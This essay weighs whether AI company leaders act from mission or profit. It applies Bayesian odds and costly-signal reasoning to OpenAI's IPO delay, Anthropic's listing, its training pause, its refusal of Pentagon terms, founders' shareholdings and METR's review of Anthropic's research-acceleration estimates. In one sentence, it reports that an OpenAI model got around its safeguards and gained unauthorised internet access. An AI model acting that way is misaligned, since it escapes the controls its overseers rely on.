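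Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Despite that headline, he had only announced an appeal, and it isn't clear whether he has since filed one. Gonzalez Rogers said there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. Even if Musk won the appeal, the ruling would probably settle only whether he had sued in time.

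Musk's other disputes with OpenAI are about competition. Swift and Wilts (2026) report in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that in July 2026 he won an order that could lead Gonzalez Rogers to consider his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. In March 2027, a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, is due to hear a separate antitrust case that his companies brought against OpenAI.

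## Whether actions can show what the motives are

The trial did not settle what the founders' motives were, and more documents might not have settled it either. Many people therefore judge leaders by what they do, especially when doing it means giving something up. An act is good evidence of a motive only if someone with a different motive would probably have acted differently.

### The odds formula

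Suppose we want to know whether a founder would put the mission or money first when the two conflict. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, shows how far an act should change our minds:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(act | mission motive) / P(act | money motive)

The prior odds are the odds we would have given before the act. P(act | mission motive) is the probability that a founder who puts the mission first would do it, and P(act | money motive) is that probability for a founder who puts money first. If the two probabilities are equal, the act is not evidence for either motive.

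Suppose Ruth, the invented founder, gives a speech about benefiting humanity. Perhaps 95 percent of mission-first founders would give one, and 90 percent of money-first founders would too. The speech is then about 1.06 times as likely (0.95/0.90) if Ruth puts the mission first, so someone who started with even odds should now think there is about a 51 percent chance that she does.

Now suppose a former employee reveals that Ruth once found a dangerous flaw nobody else would have noticed, and quietly withdrew the product at a loss of $500 million. Perhaps 20 percent of mission-first founders would do that, but only 1 percent of the others. The ratio between the two groups is 20, even though most mission-first founders wouldn't have withdrawn the product either.

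| Chance we gave the mission motive before | After the speech | After learning of the secret withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5% | 69% |
| 50% | 51% | 95% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 99.4% |

Failing to make a rare sacrifice is much weaker evidence about motives than making one. If Ruth had kept selling the product, the ratio would have been 0.80/0.99, and a 50 percent probability would have fallen only to 45 percent.

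A founder whose conviction comes from motivated reasoning still believes in the mission and may give up a lot for it. The withdrawal would therefore be evidence that Ruth isn't speaking strategically, but it wouldn't show whether she would hold her beliefs without her shares.

### When a sacrifice reveals a motive

A costly signal is an action that reveals a motive because someone without that motive would not think the sacrifice worthwhile. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain why employers might value a degree even if it taught nothing useful, as long as able people found it easier to get.

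For an AI founder, let *C* be the cost of a cautious act and *B* what the founder gains by looking responsible, such as customers, recruits and goodwill from regulators. Let *M* be the value the founder places on the safety itself. A founder who cares only about money acts if B is greater than C. A founder who also cares about safety acts if B + M is greater than C. The act separates them only when

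B < C < B + M

Suppose a delay costs $2 billion, and only the second of two founders values the added safety, at $4 billion. If the delay also brings $3 billion in goodwill, both founders will delay. If the goodwill is worth only $0.5 billion, only the second will. These are the amounts the founders expect when they decide, so someone who delayed expecting to lose $2 billion has still given evidence of a motive other than money, even if the delay turned out to be profitable.

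### Two decisions about going public

In an interview Fortune published on 12 September 2026, Altman ruled out an IPO for OpenAI that year. He said that, given everything happening with safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

The IPO delay meant that employees and investors, including Brockman, would have to wait longer for an easy way to sell their shares. Altman, who owned no OpenAI shares as far as anyone knows, gave up little money himself. OpenAI could also keep raising money privately. Investors had already put in more than $180 billion, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026).

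The rival explanation is that OpenAI was waiting for a better price. The New York Times had reported in June that the company was leaning towards a 2027 IPO, and that a top consideration was SpaceX's listing, after which SpaceX's shares jumped and then tumbled. Ma adds that markets were still volatile in September. OpenAI therefore seems to have been moving towards a delay before Altman gave safety as the reason. The announcement also gave OpenAI a competitive advantage. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) write in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* that it put "the ball squarely in Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's court".

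A founder with either motive could easily have made this decision, so it is very weak evidence of which motive was behind it. We would have stronger evidence if OpenAI stayed private in 2027 while investors were eager to buy and the safety problems remained.

Anthropic went public 68 days after Amodei called for a slowdown. The company and its founders made a great deal of money from the listing, so it was not a sacrifice. A founder who cared most about money would almost certainly have listed the company, but one who cared most about the mission and accepted the replacement argument might well have done so too, because the computing power needed to stay at the frontier is so expensive. Amodei had also asked the whole industry to slow down together, which doesn't require one company to stop raising money.

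Altman told Fortune that OpenAI's mission may call for choices that don't clearly benefit its business or its shareholders. This suggests an argument against listing, because public shareholders might make such choices harder. The founders' special voting share partly protects Anthropic from that pressure. On balance, the listing is slight evidence for the money motive.

### The six-week training delay

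On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of its next model's training, called pretraining, from November to January. He said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and make its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, harder to steal. No incident had prompted the decision. The delay would last at least six weeks, which Amodei called very substantial in such a close race.

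Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models, in September, but only after one had got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Almost any company would stop to fix that. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of motive because no such obvious problem forced it.

By pausing the release, Anthropic gave up six weeks of its lead over competitors, at the expense of its shareholders, including the founders. Yet the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and 15.9 percent by the close (ABC News). That made each founder about $3.5 billion richer on paper.

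Investors may have liked the delay, but they also had other news to react to. Nolan reports that rumours spread that weekend of a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, and Anthropic published results on cryptography the same day. What Amodei expected when he decided matters more than the rise, because the delay was not a costly signal if he expected shareholders to approve.

The founders also had less to lose by taking the risk during the lock-up, because a fall in the share price that lasted a few weeks would have ended before they could sell.

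The delay may also have been smaller than it looked. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, an insider would probably expose it.

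A third commenter pointed to Anthropic's reassignment of staff, which is harder to explain as a natural gap between training runs. According to Nolan, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Those people could otherwise have been improving its products.

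But Anthropic was also under pressure. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the IPO, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that it was not a safe AI lab. Amodei also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one, while Anthropic would try only 14 days. The difference could mean that Anthropic dislikes making sacrifices for caution, or that it thinks caution achieves little unless competitors are cautious too.

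METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has staff working inside Anthropic who might be able to settle part of this. They could ask whether Anthropic had planned to start the run in November, and what it did with the computers instead.

### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 that let the military use Claude but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new language. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the later court opinion.

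On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The designation also restricted defence contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon work.

The $200 million contract was a small loss for a company that investors valued at more than $1 trillion by November. The threat to its business with contractors was much larger, and Semafor reported that the designation could be devastating for the company's bottom line. Anthropic, and therefore all its shareholders, bore the cost. However, Anthropic may not have chosen to accept all of that cost. In early March someone leaked a memo in which Amodei attacked OpenAI and President Trump, and according to Semafor this encouraged the administration to carry out its threat.

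A cynic would say that Anthropic acted to improve its reputation. Atlas Daily's *Dario Amodei Just Declared War on Sam Altman* (2026), a weak source that credits TechCrunch, reported that Claude rose to second place in the App Store while ChatGPT uninstalls jumped 295 percent. Anthropic may have hoped to gain users, but it could hardly have relied on them to make up for a fight with the American government. It may also have wanted to establish that the government could not dictate its terms, and that motive has as much to do with power as with principle.

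The refusal was also narrow, since Anthropic was defending two limits on military use and did not oppose such use in general. In *There are no heroes in commercial AI*, Marcus praised Amodei's stand but objected that the military used Claude for targeting both before and after the dispute.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude posed a national-security risk covered by the law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Anthropic said it was considering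 further review.

The judges ruled only on whether the government could exclude Claude and did not decide why Anthropic had refused its terms. But the ruling makes it harder to dismiss the dispute as just for show, because Anthropic was still fighting seven months later and had just lost. Of the four acts, the refusal is the best evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes put a principle ahead of money.

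### Combining the evidence

Someone who broadly trusts Anthropic might estimate the probabilities like this:

| Anthropic's act | If the mission comes first | If money comes first | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing in November | 80% | 95% | 0.84 |
| Announcing the training delay | 40% | 25% | 1.6 |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | 50% | 15% | 3.3 |

Multiplying the three ratios gives about 4.5, which raises the probability that the mission comes first from 50 percent to 82 percent. A person who started at 10 percent would reach 33 percent.

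A sceptic might reply that Anthropic sells trust, so even leaders who cared only about money would have had a 40 percent chance of announcing the delay and the same chance of refusing the Pentagon. With those estimates, the combined ratio is about 1.05, so the three acts together are almost no evidence of the leaders' motives. Nobody has data that would show whose estimates are better.

Multiplying also assumes that the acts are independent evidence. If a wish to look trustworthy explains both the delay and the refusal, counting them separately exaggerates their weight. Selecting only famous sacrifices would also bias the result. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz answers that it sometimes makes a near-term sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice. A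 fair test would list the occasions when caution would have required a sacrifice before checking what Anthropic did on each.

### Are the warnings marketing?

In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejects the familiar criticism that Amodei frightens the public to protect his market position or slow down competitors. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its own favour. Garfinkle has a milder suspicion, that people in the industry may find it easier to talk about a future apocalypse than about present concerns. A leader could benefit from drawing attention away from present concerns without exaggerating anything.

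"Our technology could change the world or end it" is a good advertisement as well as a warning. A worried founder and a cynical one might both say it, so it reveals little about motives. Admitting a specific failure reveals more. When OpenAI said that one of its own models had got past its security, the news may have made the model sound powerful, but it also made OpenAI sound careless. But a company may also admit a failure because it expects the story to leak.

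A warning can also be good for business even if that isn't its purpose. Anthropic's shares rose after the training delay, and they might have risen as much whether or not Amodei was sincere.

Comparing what leaders say to different audiences would be a better test. If the warnings are marketing, leaders should sound most frightened in front of investors and reporters, and calmer among colleagues. Jacob Coxon says Anthropic's executives are more fearful in private, which is evidence against the marketing explanation. Risk warnings in an IPO filing are less useful here, because lawyers routinely list every serious danger they can think of to protect the company from lawsuits.

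### What people do with their own money

Cheng, Raina and Xiong's study of Wall Street managers' own homes shows why personal investments can reveal more than interviews. After the 2008 crash, many critics said the people who packaged and sold mortgages had known the mortgages were worthless, and those people had strong reasons to deny it.

The researchers took 400 managers from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and found their property transactions in public records. They compared these with the transactions of 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. Both groups were also well paid but had no special knowledge of mortgages. Nobody at work would have noticed if a manager had quietly sold a home between 2004 and 2006, so the managers had no need to keep up appearances.

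The managers sold no more readily than the analysts and lawyers, and their housing investments did worse overall. This is strong evidence against the idea that most of them knew. It is also a reason not to assume that AI leaders must be lying, since these managers were making money from something disastrous and apparently believed in it. However, the study covered mid-level managers, so it doesn't show what the heads of the banks thought.

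Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate applied similar reasoning to chief executives in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005). Companies often pay executives in options, which usually give them ten years to buy shares at a fixed price. Once the share price has risen a long way, a cautious executive would use some of the options, sell the shares and invest elsewhere, because their job, reputation and existing shares already depend on the company. Malmendier and Tate called executives overconfident if they repeatedly kept options with five years left to run when the share price was at least 67 percent above the fixed price.

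On average, these executives earned no more by holding on than they would have by selling and investing in the broader stock market, which suggests they weren't waiting because of inside knowledge. They seem to have been too optimistic about their own companies, and this affected how they ran them. Across 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994, their investment depended more on how much cash the company had than other executives' did. That makes sense if they thought the market undervalued their shares and so avoided selling new ones to raise money.

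In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), Malmendier and Tate found that the odds of an overconfident executive buying another company in a given year were 65 percent higher than for other executives. When an overconfident executive announced a deal, the buyer's shares fell by about 0.9 percent on average, compared with 0.1 percent for other executives. The overconfident executives were probably sincere, because they were backing their judgment with their own money, but they could still be wrong.

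Anthropic's founders have kept more than 98 percent of their shares, but this reveals little about their motives because the lock-up gives them little choice. Their decisions to sell or hold can't begin to test those motives until mid-May 2027. If a founder then told the public that Anthropic's best years were ahead while selling as fast as the rules allowed, that would suggest the founder's statements about the business were strategic. It would look worse if the founder had arranged the sales shortly before bad news.

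There would still be innocent explanations for selling shares. The founders have promised most of their shares to charity, and the charities may sell them. Anyone with nearly all their wealth in one company has good reason to diversify, and a founder may schedule sales months in advance. Keeping the shares would be just as ambiguous, since overconfident executives do that too.

Share sales would reveal even less about whether a founder expects AI to kill everyone, because cash would be as useless as shares if it did. Suppose a founder thinks that, if humanity survives, the shares will triple in ten years while other investments will grow by half. If *p* is the chance of extinction, a dollar of shares will be worth an average of 3(1 − *p*) dollars, and a dollar invested elsewhere 1.5(1 − *p*). The shares' average value is twice as high whether *p* is 1 percent or 50 percent. But a founder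 who feared a disaster that would ruin Anthropic and spare everyone else would have a reason to sell, because money invested elsewhere would survive.

The managers' housing decisions were a useful test of what they believed because their own homes would lose value in the same crash that ruined the mortgages. AI leaders' shareholdings reflect what they expect for the company, which may do well for years while putting the public at risk.

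### Comparing a company's figures with an outsider's

A third approach is to compare what a company publishes, what it believes internally, and what an outsider estimates. METR did this at Anthropic in autumn 2026.

In a public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

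A private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

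METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but disagrees about the threshold, which METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic had crossed it by the time METR published the review in November. Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended its filing to say that it had met it, because of what it expected from future models.

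Two gaps are worth separating here:

- **Between the public and private versions.** Anthropic knew about an uncertainty and left it out of the public report. That is mild evidence of strategic speech. The sentence it published was defensible, since its best estimate really was below two, but the wording made the threshold sound further away than it was.
- **Between the private version and METR's view.** Anthropic's staff thought their estimate was probably too high, while METR thought the true figure was about two. An error in this direction is what motivated reasoning would produce, because crossing the threshold would bring pressure for more caution. But honest experts could easily disagree by this much about something so hard to measure.

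The episode also contains evidence in Anthropic's favour. The company gave METR the private report and let it publish the criticism. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and named this as his first concern, which a leader trying to hide the acceleration would not have done.

A single disagreement isn't enough to distinguish bias from chance, but a long series could be. If an unbiased company is equally likely to err in either direction, there is about a 1 percent chance that at least nine of its next ten errors will favour it. METR and others could keep such a record for every AI company.

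The public can't yet check METR's conclusions in detail. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Worry about a race could reasonably lead a company to withhold such information, but so could a wish to win it.

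### What each test can separate

| Test | What it can help separate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Costly acts | Strategic speech from sincere belief | Whether a sincere belief is well-founded, motivated or a result of selection |
| Public statements against private records, such as Brockman's journal | Strategic speech from sincere belief | Whether the private belief is biased |
| Personal investments | Strategic speech about the business from sincere optimism about it | What the leader thinks about harm to the public |
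| Private estimates against an outsider's | Well-founded conviction from motivated conviction, over many estimates | Selection, since a company that recruits optimists would make similar errors |
| Colleagues with more and less valuable shares | Motivated conviction from well-founded conviction and selection | The influence of control and status |
| Insiders against equally informed people who never joined | Selection from well-founded conviction | Whether the outsiders are the biased ones |

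The most famous acts of AI leaders mostly belong in the first row, so they help show whether the leaders are lying. Many critics now think motivated conviction is more likely than lying. The useful evidence on that would come from the fourth and fifth rows, and researchers have collected very little of it.

### Critics have motives too

Defenders of the leaders object that anyone's views can be attributed to self-interest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, would probably lose donors if it announced that AI was safe. Journalists attract readers with scandals. METR has a reason to find problems, since it exists because people worry about AI, but it also has a reason not to offend the companies it relies on for access.

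The objection is fair, and critics should face the same tests. These are whether they have given anything up, whether they say the same things in private as in public, and whether their forecasts keep missing in the same direction. Yudkowsky, for instance, started his institute in 2000 to build superintelligent AI quickly, and changed course when he decided that this was dangerous. That is some evidence that he can reject a belief he has built an organisation on, though it happened a long time ago.

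The critics' financial stakes are usually thousands of times smaller than a founder's, which probably makes some difference. But people in the bargaining experiments showed a strong bias with only a few dollars at stake, so a small salary doesn't make anyone impartial.

A more basic objection is that a bad motive doesn't refute an argument. If Amodei argues that a company in second place can't slow the race by quitting, his argument is as sound as it would be from anyone else, and we can check its steps ourselves. Motive matters when we have to take someone's word about something, such as safety test results that only the company has seen.

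Suppose a founder would say that a new model is safe 98 percent of the time if it was safe, and 70 percent of the time if it wasn't. The ratio of those figures is 1.4, so if we thought the model had a 50 percent chance of being safe, hearing the founder say so should raise that to 58 percent. An outside evaluator who would approve 90 percent of safe models and 15 percent of unsafe ones has a ratio of 6, so their approval should raise the chance from 50 percent to 86 percent. If we discover that the founder is biased, we should give their word less weight, but the bias is not evidence that the model is dangerous.
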